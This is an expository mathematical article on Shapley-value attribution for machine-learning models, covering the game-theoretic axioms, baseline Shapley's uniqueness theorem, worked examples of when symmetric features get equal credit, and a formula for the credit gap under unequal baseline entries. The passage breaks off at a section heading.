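# Shapley-value attribution and the choice of baseline: when symmetric inputs receive equal credit

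## Shapley values, baselines and the axioms

Shapley-value attribution is a family of methods for explaining a single prediction of a machine-learning model. These methods divide the model's output among the input's features, giving each feature a number, called its credit, that may be positive or negative. The rule for dividing the output comes from cooperative game theory, the study of how a group should share what its members earn or spend together. Lloyd Shapley published the rule in 1953. The model needs a value for every feature to produce an output, so these methods use stand-in values, called the baseline, for features they treat as absent. The choice of baseline affects the credits and can determine whether two features with the same role in the model and the same value in the input get the same credit.

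### Dividing a prediction among features

Sundararajan and Najmi (2020), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, call this task the attribution problem. In their example, a model makes loan decisions, and an applicant can learn from the credits how much each feature influenced the outcome. The idea comes from cost sharing, where several players share a service and must split its cost. In attribution, the model replaces the cost function, the features are the players, and the credits are their shares.

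The model f is a function that turns n numbers into one number (for a classifier, the score of one class). The input x = (x₁, …, xₙ) is the vector whose prediction f(x) needs explaining; some papers call it the "explicand". The baseline x′ is a second vector of the same length. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) lists a vector of zeros, the population mean and, for images, a blurred picture among common choices.

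A coalition S is a set of features that keep their input values while the rest count as absent. If a loan model uses income, debt and age, the coalition {income, age} stands for an applicant with the real income and age but the baseline's debt. There are 2ⁿ coalitions, from the empty set ∅ to the set N of all features. The value function v assigns to each coalition the output of the model when only its features are present. With a single baseline,

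v(S) = f(input values on S, baseline values elsewhere),

so that v(N) = f(x) and v(∅) = f(x′). The Shapley values of this particular v go by the name of baseline Shapley. Other value functions average the output over many baselines, or over data that agree with the input on S.

Game theorists usually require v(∅) = 0. Merrick and Taly (2019), in *The Explanation Game*, meet this requirement by subtracting the baseline's output from the value of every coalition. This doesn't change any input's credit, because the Shapley formula uses only differences between coalition values.

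### The Shapley formula

The marginal contribution of feature i to a coalition S that lacks it is v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S). The Shapley value of i is a weighted average of these contributions. With s for the number of features in S,

φᵢ(v) = Σ over all S ⊆ N∖{i} of [s! (n − s − 1)! / n!] · [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)].

The weights in the formula come from averaging over orderings of the features. Suppose we start from the baseline and switch the n features to their input values one at a time, in a random order, with all n! orders equally likely. Then φᵢ(v) is the average change in the output when feature i is switched. A coalition S of s features is exactly the set that comes before i in s! (n − s − 1)! orders, since there are s! ways to order the features in S and (n − s − 1)! ways to order those after i. Dividing this count by n! gives the weight on S in the formula.

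For f = x₁ + 2·x₂ with input (1, 1) and baseline (0, 0), the four coalition values are v(∅) = 0, v({1}) = 1, v({2}) = 2 and v({1, 2}) = 3. If feature 1 switches from its baseline value to its input value first, it raises the output from 0 to 1, and feature 2 then raises it from 1 to 3. If feature 2 switches first, it raises the output from 0 to 2, and feature 1 then raises it from 2 to 3. Feature 1 gets a credit of 1 and feature 2 a credit of 2 in both orders, so their Shapley values, which average the credits over the orders, are also 1 and 2.

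The orders agree here only because the model is a plain sum. For f = x₁·x₂ at the same two points, the first feature to switch adds 0 and the second adds 1. Averaging over the two orders gives each feature ½.

### Four axioms for a game

Other averages are possible, and Gevaert and Saeys (2024), in *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition*, use a small game to show what can go wrong with them. Players 1, 2 and 3 are worth 1, 2 and 4 alone. The pair {1, 2} is worth 3, {1, 3} is worth 5, {2, 3} is worth 7, and all three together are worth 8. Suppose each player receives the average worth of the coalitions they belong to. The shares are 4.25, 5 and 6, which add up to almost twice the 8 available. Player 1 receives 4.25 despite adding exactly 1 to every coalition, and would receive 5.75 if player 2 added 3 more to every coalition.

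Axioms rule out such results in advance. The four classical ones concern a value function v and the credits φᵢ(v):

- Efficiency: the credits sum to v(N) − v(∅). Other names for it are completeness and local accuracy.
- Symmetry: if v(S ∪ {i}) = v(S ∪ {j}) for every coalition S that contains neither i nor j, then φᵢ(v) = φⱼ(v).
- Dummy: if v(S ∪ {i}) = v(S) for every coalition S without i, then φᵢ(v) = 0.
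- Linearity: for any two games v and w and any numbers a and b, φᵢ(a·v + b·w) = a·φᵢ(v) + b·φᵢ(w).

The terminology varies. Gevaert and Saeys reserve "dummy" for a player who adds the same amount to every coalition, like player 1 above, and say "null" when that amount is zero.

Shapley proved in 1953 that, for a given set of players, the formula above is the only rule that satisfies all four axioms on every game. He used three axioms himself, which the Encyclopedia of Mathematics lists in its entry *Shapley value* and lecture notes from the Indian Institute of Science call symmetry, linearity and carrier. The carrier axiom combines efficiency with the dummy property. Shapley also stated symmetry in a stronger form, which many authors now call anonymity. It requires that if the players exchange names, their credits move with the names. This implies the symmetry axiom among the four, because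 exchanging two interchangeable players leaves the game unchanged, so their credits must be equal.

The proof of uniqueness uses unanimity games. The unanimity game of a non-empty coalition T gives the value 1 to every coalition that contains all of T and 0 to every other. A player outside T never adds anything, so it receives 0 by the dummy axiom. The members of T are interchangeable, so they receive equal credits by symmetry. These credits sum to 1 by efficiency, so each member receives 1 divided by the size of T. With n players, there are 2ⁿ − 1 unanimity games, and every game with v(∅) = 0 is a weighted sum of them in exactly one way. By linearity, the credits in the unanimity games therefore determine the credits in every such game.

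In the three-player game the weighted sum is u₁ + 2·u₂ + 4·u₃ + u₂₃, where u₂₃ is the unanimity game of players 2 and 3. Together these two players produce one extra unit, which they split equally. The Shapley values are 1, 2.5 and 4.5, which sum to 8. Player 1 receives exactly the one unit they add.

Neyman (1989), in *Uniqueness of the Shapley Value*, showed that the axioms determine the Shapley value of a game v even if we apply them only to games formed by adding and subtracting v's subgames. This greatly weakens the objection that an explanation involves a single game, while the usual uniqueness theorem assumes a rule for all games.

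### From the game to the model

The four axioms remain the standard argument for Shapley values in machine learning. *TopoSHAP* (2026), which applies Shapley values to topological deep learning, lists all four axioms and credits them with the method's adoption in the field. But the axioms are statements about v rather than f, which is what readers of an explanation want to know about.

The difficulty, as Sundararajan and Najmi put it, is that there are "two functions at work here", the model f and the set function v. In game theory v is given as part of the problem, but in attribution someone has to build it from the model, the input and some way of representing absent features. The Shapley value satisfies the four axioms for whatever v results, but whether v preserves a property of f depends on how v was built.

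Merrick and Taly give a hiring example in which symmetric inputs receive unequal credit. A moving company's model outputs 1 if an applicant is male and a good lifter, and 0 otherwise. The model treats the two features alike, and the applicant has the value 1 on both. In the company's data, 90% of applicants are male and 50% are good lifters. KernelSHAP, a widely used method, fills in absent features with values from the data. The coalition {male} has the value 0.5, since half of all applicants are good lifters, and {lifter} has the value 0.9. With v(∅) = 0.5 and v(N) = 1, being male receives a credit of 0.05 and lifting receives 0.45. If absent features are instead filled in with 0 or 1 with equal probability, both features receive 0.375.

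Neither result violates the symmetry axiom, which applies only to features that are interchangeable in the game v. Under KernelSHAP, the two features are interchangeable in f but not in v, because they have different values as one-member coalitions.

Il Idrissi, Fernandes Machado and Charpentier (2025), in *Beyond Shapley Values*, conclude that the axioms govern only how a method aggregates the coalition values, and that no aggregation can correct a poorly chosen value function. Gevaert and Saeys similarly explain that Shapley's uniqueness result does not carry over to models, because one can freely change how features are removed and still satisfy every axiom about the game. Il Idrissi and colleagues go further, arguing that the axioms justify very little in this setting, apart from efficiency. That seems right for axioms about the value function v, but it does not follow for axioms about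 the model f, which are also available.

Gevaert and Saeys also give the exact condition under which symmetry passes from f to v. Suppose f is symmetric in features i and j, meaning that swapping their values never changes its output, and suppose xᵢ = xⱼ. The condition requires that removing i together with any set of other features leave the same output as removing j together with that set. If a way of representing absent features fails this condition, aggregating with Shapley values cannot make up for it.

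### Axioms for the model

Sundararajan and Najmi restate the axioms as requirements on f, x and x′, and three of the restatements are close to the originals. Under dummy, a feature that never affects the model's output receives no credit. Under linearity, the credits for a weighted sum of two models are the same weighted sum of the credits for each. Under efficiency, the credits sum to f(x) − f(x′). Baseline Shapley satisfies dummy because switching an irrelevant feature never changes the model's output on a mixed input, and it satisfies linearity because each v(S) is f evaluated at one point.

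The symmetry axiom changes more between games and models. For models, variables i and j must receive equal credit if the function is "symmetric in two variables i and j", the input satisfies xᵢ = xⱼ, and the baseline satisfies x′ᵢ = x′ⱼ. The two equations have no counterpart in the game axiom, where a player is either present or absent and has no value that could differ from another player's. Sundararajan and Najmi call the requirement natural and its justification obvious, and baseline Shapley satisfies it.

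Anonymity also has a version for models. If f is symmetric in i and j, then exchanging entries i and j in both the input and the baseline must exchange their credits. This version has fewer premises because it does not require any values to be equal. Baseline Shapley also has this property, since the exchange only relabels the coalitions, and the relabelling form of symmetry then implies that the credits are exchanged.

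Two further axioms have no analogue in a game of present and absent players. The first, affine scale invariance, requires that credits not depend on an input's units. Suppose f₁ takes a temperature in Fahrenheit and f₂ is the same model rewritten for Celsius, so that f₂ at a temperature t equals f₁ at 1.8·t + 32. The credits for f₁ and f₂ must then be equal when both the input and the baseline are converted. The general axiom allows any conversion c·xᵢ + d with c ≠ 0. Baseline Shapley satisfies it because every coalition has the same value in either unit. The baseline has to be converted because 0 °C corresponds to 32 °F. Entering zero in both versions would compare the input with two different temperatures.

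Scale invariance also shows that the conditions of the symmetry axiom are sufficient but not necessary for equal credit. For f = x₁ + x₂ with input (1, 1) and baseline (0, 0), both credits are 1. Expressing feature 1 in units ten times smaller changes the model to x₁/10 + x₂ and the input to (10, 1). The function is no longer symmetric and the input values differ, but both credits are still 1.

Demand monotonicity requires that if f never decreases as feature i increases, then raising xᵢ with everything else fixed never lowers the credit of i. Baseline Shapley satisfies this because xᵢ enters only the coalitions that contain i, and these have a plus sign in the formula for φᵢ. Sundararajan and Najmi also list proportionality, which requires the credits to be proportional to the input values when f depends only on the sum of the features and the baseline is zero. Integrated gradients, a method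 that uses derivatives along a line from the baseline to the input, satisfies proportionality, but baseline Shapley in general does not.

The additional axioms are needed for uniqueness because infinitely many methods satisfy dummy, efficiency, linearity and symmetry when features can take any real value. Sundararajan and Najmi prove that baseline Shapley is the only one that also satisfies affine scale invariance and demand monotonicity, under minor technical conditions. Their proof turns attribution into a cost-sharing problem. They use scale invariance to move the baseline to zero and make the input values non-negative, then use linearity to split the model into a difference of two non-decreasing functions. A known cost-sharing theorem determines the credits for each function. Their final statement omits efficiency from the list of axioms, although the cost-sharing theorem includes it.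 Uniqueness requires efficiency, because a method that doubled every credit would satisfy the other axioms. Their result identifies a unique method for each given baseline x′ but provides no basis for choosing the baseline.

### Why efficiency always holds

Efficiency holds for every value function, and the proof takes only a few lines. Consider three features in the order 2, 3, 1. Their contributions along this order are

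[v({2}) − v(∅)] + [v({2, 3}) − v({2})] + [v(N) − v({2, 3})].

Every term except v(N) and v(∅) appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the sum is v(N) − v(∅). This holds for any order and any number of features. Shapley values average the features' contributions over all orders, so they also sum to v(N) − v(∅).

The argument assumes nothing about v and does not require the orders to be equally likely. Il Idrissi and colleagues note that any probability distribution over orders gives an efficient division. Efficiency is therefore weak evidence that a division treats features fairly. Sundararajan and Najmi consider the product x₁·x₂·x₃ and a method that always uses the order 1, 2, 3. With an input of ones and a baseline of zeros, this method gives the whole credit of 1 to the third feature. Both this division and the Shapley values, which are ⅓ each, sum to the correct total.

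With a single baseline x′, efficiency requires the credits to sum to f(x) − f(x′), so it constrains them only through the baseline's output. It does not restrict how the baseline's individual entries affect the division. In the example f = x₁ + 2·x₂ with input (1, 1), the baselines (0, 0) and (2, −1) both have output 0, so the total is 3 in each case. The credits are 1 and 2 for the first baseline, and −1 and 4 for the second.

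## One baseline with equal entries

The simplest case is a single baseline with the same entry for both features of a pair. A vector of zeros or an all-black image meets this condition for every pair of features. Then two features that play the same role in the model and have the same value in the input receive equal baseline Shapley credits. Sundararajan and Najmi omit the proof because they consider it easy, but it shows where the result depends on the baseline.

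### Why the credits are equal

Suppose f is symmetric in features i and j, both have the value a in the input, and both have the value b in the baseline. Take any coalition S that contains neither of them. Let r stand for the values of all the other features, which come from the input for features in S and from the baseline for the rest. Writing the values of i and j first,

v(S ∪ {i}) = f(a, b, r) and v(S ∪ {j}) = f(b, a, r).

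Swapping the values of i and j turns one of these points into the other. Since f is symmetric, it has the same output at both, so v(S ∪ {i}) = v(S ∪ {j}) for every such S. The two features are therefore interchangeable in the game, and the symmetry property of the Shapley value gives them equal credit.

In the earlier example f = x₁·x₂, with input (1, 1) and baseline (0, 0), the two points are (1, 0) and (0, 1). The output is 0 at both, so each feature received ½.

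The proof places no condition on the baseline entries of the other features. For example, f = (x₁ + x₂)·x₃ is symmetric in features 1 and 2 only. With input (2, 2, 3) and baseline (1, 1, 0), any coalition without feature 3 has value 0. The coalition {3} has value 6, {1, 3} and {2, 3} both have value 9, and all three features together have value 12. Features 1 and 2 each receive a credit of 1.5, and feature 3 receives 9.

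Subtracting the Shapley formula for j from the formula for i gives a more general result. The terms v(S) and v(S ∪ {i, j}) cancel, which leaves

φᵢ − φⱼ = Σ over all S ⊆ N∖{i, j} of [s! (n − s − 2)! / (n − 1)!] · [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S ∪ {j})].

The weights are positive and sum to 1, so the difference between the credits of i and j is a weighted average of the differences v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S ∪ {j}). If f is symmetric in i and j, and the two features have equal input values and equal baseline entries, every one of these differences is zero and the features receive equal credit. With two features, the average has a single term, and φ₁ − φ₂ = v({1}) − v({2}).

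The formula also ranks features that are not quite symmetric. If S ∪ {i} is never worth more than S ∪ {j}, then i cannot receive more credit than j. *Explaining Risks* (Chen, 2025) calls this pairwise monotonicity and gives an example from credit scoring. One feature counts a borrower's payments that are less than three months late, and another counts those more than three months late. Each additional payment in the second group should raise the predicted risk of default more than one in the first. Suppose the model behaves this way everywhere, the borrower has the same number of each, and the baseline is zero for both. Replacing the payments in the first group with the same number in the second can then only raise the output, so the second count receives at least as much credit as the first.

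Equal credit also follows from anonymity, without any reference to coalitions. Anonymity requires that swapping i and j also swaps their credits. If their entries are equal in both the input and the baseline, the swap changes nothing, so each credit stays the same. The two credits must therefore be equal. This holds for every anonymous method, so equal credit is not a reason to prefer baseline Shapley to other anonymous methods.

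### Equal credit for unequal values

Features with different input values can also receive equal credit, and not only after a change of units. For f = min(x₁, x₂) with input (5, 1) and baseline (0, 0), the coalition values are

- v(∅) = min(0, 0) = 0,
- v({1}) = min(5, 0) = 0,
- v({2}) = min(0, 1) = 0,
- v({1, 2}) = min(5, 1) = 1.

Whichever feature switches first adds 0, and the other adds 1. Averaged over the two orders, each feature receives ½, even though their values are 5 and 1. The symmetry axiom for models does not apply here because its premise xᵢ = xⱼ fails. The credits are equal because v({1}) = v({2}), which is the only condition required when there are two features.

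The February 2020 preprint by Sundararajan and Najmi gives different figures for this example, 2.5 for the first feature and −1.5 for the second, which do not follow from its own definition of baseline Shapley. They find these figures reasonable because, in their view, x₁ pushes the minimum up and x₂ pushes it down. The figures sum to 1, so they pass an efficiency check, but they violate demand monotonicity. If x₂ were at its baseline value of 0, switching it would change nothing, so its credit would be 0. The minimum never decreases as x₂ increases, so raising x₂ from 0 to 1 cannot lower its credit to −1.5.

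The printed figures are the Shapley values of a different game, in which absent features drop out of the minimum instead of taking the value 0. In that game {1} is worth 5, {2} is worth 1, both together are worth 1, and the empty coalition is worth 0. This may be where the figures came from. Both calculations use the same model, input and Shapley formula, so their results differ only because of the value function.

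### Why the four classical axioms are not enough

Efficiency, symmetry, dummy and linearity determine the credits in a game, but not in a model with continuous features. A game with n players consists only of its 2ⁿ coalition values. For a model with two features, these are the outputs at the four corners of a rectangle, with the baseline at one corner and the input at the opposite one. An attribution method can also use the model's outputs at points inside the rectangle.

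Sun and Sundararajan (2011), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Multilinear Functions*, describe a large family of attribution methods called path methods. A path method moves from the baseline to the input along some path and gives each feature the change in output caused by its own movement. These attributions always sum to the total change in output. To show why the whole path matters, they use the example of a firm whose spending is the product of the quantity it buys, the price and the exchange rate. These rise from 4, 1 and 1 to 5, 12 and 1.5, so spending rises by 86, from 4 to 90. Multiplying each feature's change by the derivative at the final point gives 18, 82.5 and 30, which sum to 130.5. Baseline Shapley is a path method that averages over the n! paths that change the n features one at a time, each directly from its baseline value to its input value. It attributes about 8.6 of the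 increase to quantity, 62.3 to price and 15.1 to the exchange rate.

Integrated gradients follow the straight line instead. They also satisfy the four axioms, but they generally give different credits from baseline Shapley. For f = (x₁ + x₂)³ with input (5, 1) and baseline (0, 0), Sundararajan and Najmi report credits of 170 and 46 for baseline Shapley and 180 and 36 for integrated gradients. Any weighted average of the two methods also satisfies the axioms, because averaging preserves each of them, so infinitely many methods satisfy them. Symmetry does little to narrow them down here, since it applies only where two features have equal input values and equal baseline entries.

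Demand monotonicity rules out integrated gradients and all of these averages. The function min(x₁, x₂) is again an example, with a baseline of zeros and x₂ = 1. When x₁ = 0.9, the first feature is smaller along the whole line from the baseline to the input, so integrated gradients give it the full credit of 0.9. When x₁ = 1.1, the second feature is smaller and the first receives 0. The first feature's credit therefore falls as its value rises, even though the model never decreases in x₁. Under baseline Shapley, its credit rises from 0.45 to 0.5. An average of the two methods with weight λ on baseline Shapley jumps down by 1 − λ as x₁ passes 1, so it violates the axiom unless λ = 1.

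Scale invariance is needed to exclude other methods. *Three methods to share joint costs or surplus* (Friedman and Moulin, 1999) compares the cost-sharing counterparts of baseline Shapley and integrated gradients with a third method, serial cost sharing. This method raises all features from zero at the same speed and stops each one at its input value. It satisfies demand monotonicity, since raising xᵢ only lets feature i continue for longer. But whether features rise at the same speed depends on their units. For x₁·x₂ with input (5, 1), both features rise to 1 together and receive ½ each. Feature 1 then continues alone to 5 and receives another 4, so the credits are 4.5 and 0.5. If feature 1 is measured in units five times as large, the model becomes 5·x₁·x₂, the input becomes (1, 1), and the credits are 2.5 each. Baseline Shapley gives 2.5 each in both versions.

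### The uniqueness theorem for baseline Shapley

Friedman and Moulin proved the theorem that singles out baseline Shapley. It applies to cost-sharing problems in which the baseline is zero, the input values are non-negative demands, and the cost never decreases as a demand increases. Under a technical condition that Sun and Sundararajan state as continuity of the cost shares near zero, the only methods that satisfy additivity, dummy, scale invariance and demand monotonicity are the random-order methods. These switch the features one at a time, like baseline Shapley, but may give some orders more weight than others. The only random-order method that also satisfies anonymity is the Shapley-Shubik method, which is baseline Shapley with a baseline of zeros.

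To see the last step, let T be a set of features and let f be their product, with an input of ones and a baseline of zeros. In any order, the product stays at 0 until the last member of T switches to 1, and that member receives the full credit of 1. Symmetry requires each member of T to receive the same credit, so each must come last within T equally often. These products are the unanimity games in another form, so linearity again extends the result to every game. Symmetry is therefore enough here, and Sundararajan and Najmi use it in place of the stronger anonymity axiom.

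Models need not meet the conditions of a cost-sharing problem, but Sundararajan and Najmi's conversion deals with this. For example, the model f = x₁·x₂ with baseline (1, 1) and input (0, 2) has feature 1 falling by 1 and feature 2 rising by 1. Substituting u₁ = 1 − x₁ and u₂ = x₂ − 1 moves the baseline to (0, 0) and the input to (1, 1), and the model becomes g = (1 − u₁)·(1 + u₂). The credits stay the same because of affine scale invariance.

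The new model g still decreases in u₁, at a rate of at most 2 on the square between the baseline and the input. Adding 2·u₁ + 2·u₂ cancels this decrease, so g is the difference between two non-decreasing functions, g + 2·u₁ + 2·u₂ and 2·u₁ + 2·u₂. The cost-sharing theorem applies to each, giving credits of 0.5 and 2.5 for the first function and 2 and 2 for the second. By linearity, the credits for g are −1.5 and 0.5. Baseline Shapley gives the same result when applied directly to f, where v(∅) = 1, v({1}) = 0, v({2}) = 2 and v({1, 2}) = 0.

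The substitution for feature 1 reverses its direction, so the conversion requires the form of affine scale invariance that allows a negative scale factor. Sun and Sundararajan's version of the axiom covers only positive factors. Sundararajan and Najmi's preprint also has a small error in its proof. It reverses a feature when its input value is negative, but it should do so when the input value is below the baseline. With an input value of 1 and a baseline value of 3, the preprint's rule leaves the feature at −2, which is not a valid demand. Correcting the rule repairs the proof.

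They probably leave efficiency out of their list of axioms because they consider it part of the framing of the attribution problem, as they say elsewhere. Sun and Sundararajan include efficiency in their definition of an attribution, so their theorems don't need to list it.

### Objections to the transfer from cost sharing

In 2011, Sun and Sundararajan wrote that it was "not clear" whether the uniqueness results carry over to models, though they suspected the results would with some modification. They also showed that one cannot simply compute the credits from zero to the input and subtract the credits from zero to the baseline. For x₁·x₂ with baseline (1, 1) and input (1, 3), this method gives each feature 1.5 − 0.5 = 1, although feature 1 has not changed. Baseline Shapley gives 0 to feature 1 and 2 to feature 2.

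In 2017, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan used a cost-sharing theorem to support a uniqueness claim for integrated gradients, treating cost sharing as attribution with the baseline fixed at zero. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) accepts this correspondence but objects that the two settings allow different functions and methods. For example, the cost-sharing theorem considers only continuously differentiable cost functions and only paths along which no feature reverses direction.

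This objection has less force against the theorem for baseline Shapley, whose proof explicitly covers non-zero baselines, features that fall and models that decrease. But it does reveal a limit. Sundararajan and Najmi assume that the model's derivatives are bounded, because otherwise no linear function would be steep enough to cancel every decrease. A decision tree's output jumps between values, so their proof does not cover tree models. Baseline Shapley still satisfies the axioms for these models, and the equal-credit result also holds because its proof uses no derivatives.

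Another difficulty is that the theorem requires the axioms to hold for all functions, while several methods may satisfy every axiom on the particular model someone wants to explain. Sun and Sundararajan cite Redekop's observation that the cost-sharing version of integrated gradients satisfies the axioms for Shapley-Shubik whenever marginal costs are increasing, as they are for the model (x₁ + x₂)³ with non-negative features. The axioms then allow both the 170/46 division and the 180/36 division, and the two methods can be distinguished only by how they behave on other models. Neyman's theorem resolves a similar problem for games, but its axioms concern v, so it does not settle how to treat the model inside the box between the baseline and the input.

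Baseline Shapley and integrated gradients give the same credits when the model is the sum of a multilinear function and functions of single features. For any other model, they differ for some baseline and input. A function is multilinear if it is a weighted sum of products, each containing any feature at most once, such as x₁·x₂ + 3·x₃. Sun and Sundararajan prove that only one method satisfies dummy, additivity, anonymity, affine scale invariance and a sign condition on this class of models. The sign condition requires non-negative credit for a feature that rises from its baseline value if the model never decreases in it. The ½ each for x₁·x₂ is therefore more secure than the ½ each for min(x₁, x₂), which integrated gradients do not reproduce.

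### Is the symmetry axiom redundant?

All of these uniqueness results include symmetry or anonymity among their premises. In 2017, Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee claimed that explanations of models could do without it. Their paper *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* introduced SHAP, the best-known family of Shapley-value methods, and argued that efficiency, which they call local accuracy, determines the credits together with two other properties:

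- Missingness gives a credit of 0 to any feature that is missing from the input.
- Consistency compares two models. If feature i adds at least as much to every coalition in the second model as in the first, its credit in the second must be at least as large.

Lundberg and Lee built on Peyton Young's 1985 theorem that the Shapley value is the only rule satisfying efficiency, symmetry and strong monotonicity, the game-theoretic version of consistency. They held that consistency already implies symmetry. If they were right, equal credit for interchangeable features would follow from the other properties.

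Sundararajan and Najmi call the claim incorrect. Their counterexample again applies the method that always uses the order 1, 2, 3 to x₁·x₂·x₃. The input is (1, 1, 1), and this time absent features are filled in from a distribution where each feature is independently 1 with a small probability ε and 0 otherwise. Features 1, 2 and 3 receive credits of ε² − ε³, ε − ε² and 1 − ε. With ε = 0.1 these are 0.009, 0.09 and 0.9, while the Shapley values are 0.333 each. As ε approaches 0, the credits approach 0, 0 and 1, the same as with a single baseline of zeros.

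The fixed-order method satisfies all three properties. Its credits add up to the correct total, and a missing feature receives nothing if the method leaves it out of the order. The method is consistent because each credit is the feature's contribution to one particular coalition. If the feature contributes at least as much to every coalition in another model, its credit in that model is at least as large.

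van Batenburg (2025), in *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations*, a bachelor's thesis at the University of Amsterdam, gives a smaller counterexample with a full proof. Two features are each worth 1 alone and 3 together, and the empty coalition is worth 0. Removing feature 1 from the full set lowers the value from 3 to 1, so it receives 2. Removing feature 2 afterwards lowers the value from 1 to 0, so it receives 1. The Shapley values are 1.5 each. The model x₁ + x₂ + x₁·x₂ produces exactly this game with input (1, 1) and baseline (0, 0). Both features play the same role and have equal input values and equal baseline entries, yet a method with all three of Lundberg and Lee's properties gives one of them twice the credit of the other.

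Van Batenburg traces the mistake to a step in their proof that exchanges i and j, which already requires symmetry. Consistency only compares the credit of one feature in two models, while pairwise monotonicity compares the credit of two features in the same model. Pairwise monotonicity does imply symmetry, because interchangeable features satisfy its condition in both directions.

The thesis finds two further problems, both involving missing features. Suppose that feature 2 is missing from the input, that each feature is worth 1 alone, and that the two are worth 2 together. Missingness gives feature 2 a credit of 0. If symmetry also applies to missing features, feature 1 must receive 0 too, but local accuracy requires the credits to sum to 1, so no method can satisfy all three requirements. The second problem is that the formula in the claim, as van Batenburg reads it, divides by the factorial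 of the number of all features, including missing ones. In his example with two present features and one missing feature, it gives credits of ½, ½ and 0, which sum to 1 instead of 2.

His corrected theorem requires symmetry and consistency only for features present in the input and coalitions of those features. With these restrictions, local accuracy, missingness, symmetry and consistency determine the Shapley values. The proof translates each explanation into a rule for games and applies Young's theorem.

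Sarpong and Commey's July 2026 survey repeats the incorrect version. It states that any additive explanation satisfying local accuracy, missingness and consistency must equal the Shapley values, and it cites Lundberg and Lee for the proof. The survey defines a missing feature as one whose input value equals its baseline value. The fixed-order method also satisfies this version of missingness, since switching such a feature never changes the output. Requiring the explanation to be additive does not rule out the method either, because any credits with the right total can serve as the coefficients of an additive explanation.

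## One baseline with unequal entries

The population mean usually has different entries for different features, and so does any real person or record used as the baseline. Two features with the same role in the model and the same value in the input can then receive different credit. The size of the difference depends on the two baseline entries and on how the model responds to them.

### A formula for the credit gap

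Suppose again that f is symmetric in features i and j and that both have the value a in the input, but let their baseline entries x′ᵢ and x′ⱼ differ. Take a coalition S that contains neither feature, and let r stand for the values of all the others, as before. Adding i to S leaves j at its baseline entry, and adding j leaves i at its own. Therefore

v(S ∪ {i}) = f(a, x′ⱼ, r) and v(S ∪ {j}) = f(x′ᵢ, a, r) = f(a, x′ᵢ, r),

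where the last step uses the symmetry of f. With equal baseline entries these two outputs were the same. Now they belong to two points that differ in one place, where one point has x′ⱼ and the other has x′ᵢ. Substituting them into the earlier formula for φᵢ − φⱼ gives the credit gap:

φᵢ − φⱼ = Σ over all S ⊆ N∖{i, j} of [s! (n − s − 2)! / (n − 1)!] · [f(a, x′ⱼ, r) − f(a, x′ᵢ, r)].

In each term, r takes input values on S and baseline values elsewhere.

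Each weight is the sum of two Shapley weights. The value v(S ∪ {i}) enters φᵢ with weight s! (n − s − 1)! / n!, because i can join S. It also enters φⱼ with a minus sign and weight (s + 1)! (n − s − 2)! / n!, because j can join S ∪ {i}. Subtracting φⱼ from φᵢ therefore adds the two weights, which gives s! (n − s − 2)! / n! times (n − s − 1) + (s + 1) = n, or s! (n − s − 2)! / (n − 1)!.

There are (n − 2)! / [s! (n − s − 2)!] coalitions of s features that contain neither i nor j. Multiplying this number by the weight of each coalition gives a total weight of 1/(n − 1) for each size. The sizes run from 0 to n − 2, so there are n − 1 of them and the weights sum to 1. The gap is therefore a weighted average in which every coalition size counts equally.

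The model (x₁ + x₂)·x₃ from the previous section shows the formula at work. With input (2, 2, 3) and baseline (1, 1, 0), the credits were 1.5, 1.5 and 9. Now lower the baseline entry of feature 2 from 1 to 0. There are two coalitions without features 1 and 2, each with weight ½:

- For the empty coalition, x₃ is 0 and the output is 0 whatever the other features are, so the difference is 0.
- For {3}, x₃ is 3. The output is 9 at (2, 1, 3) and 6 at (2, 0, 3), so the difference is 3.

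Feature 2 therefore receives 1.5 more than feature 1. The full credits are 1.5, 3 and 7.5. The total is still 12 because the output is 0 at both baselines. Feature 3's credit has fallen from 9 to 7.5, even though its baseline entry has not changed.

### How large the gap is and which feature gains

Suppose the model's output changes by at most L when either feature changes by one unit and everything else stays fixed. Each difference in the formula is then at most L times the distance between the two baseline entries. An average cannot exceed the largest of its terms, so

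|φᵢ − φⱼ| ≤ L · |x′ᵢ − x′ⱼ|.

Baseline entries that are nearly equal thus give nearly equal credits, unless the model is very steep.

If the model never decreases as either feature increases, and x′ᵢ is lower than x′ⱼ, feature i receives at least as much credit as j, because f(a, x′ⱼ, r) is at least f(a, x′ᵢ, r) for every coalition. If the model never increases as either feature increases, j receives at least as much credit as i.

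This ranking applies to signed credits. For x₁ + x₂ with input (0, 0) and baseline (1, 2), the credits are −1 and −2. Feature 1 has the lower baseline entry and the higher credit, but a chart that ranks features by the absolute value of their credits would put feature 2 first.

With two features, the gap is the single difference f(a, x′₂) − f(a, x′₁). The following table gives the credits for five symmetric models, all with input (1, 1) and baseline (0, 0.5).

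| Model | v(∅) | v({1}) | v({2}) | v({1, 2}) | Credit of feature 1 | Credit of feature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ + x₂ | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| x₁·x₂ | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| max(x₁, x₂) | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 1 if x₁ + x₂ ≥ 1.6, otherwise 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 if x₁ + x₂ ≥ 1.4, otherwise 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Unequal baseline entries do not always produce unequal credit. The sum and the product both have a gap of 0.5, the largest the bound allows with L = 1. The maximum has no gap, because when one feature is at 1, the maximum is 1 whether the other is at 0 or 0.5. The step function with threshold 1.6 also has no gap, because neither 1 + 0.5 nor 0 + 1 reaches the threshold.

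Lowering the threshold to 1.4 places it between these two sums, so feature 1 receives all the credit. A step function has no finite L, so the bound does not apply, and even a tiny difference in the baseline can have this effect. For example, with baseline (0, 0.01) and a threshold of 1.005, the credits are again 1 and 0. The same can happen with decision trees, because their outputs also jump.

The gap between the credits of features 1 and 2 can also vanish because positive and negative differences cancel. This happens for the model (x₁ + x₂)·x₃ with input (1, 1, 1) and baseline (0, 0.5, −1). When feature 3 is at −1, the model decreases in the first two features, so switching only feature 1 to its input value gives an output 0.5 lower than switching only feature 2. When feature 3 is at 1, the output is 0.5 higher instead. The two differences average to 0, so features 1 and 2 each get a credit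 of 0, and feature 3 gets 2.5.

### Zero credit at the baseline value

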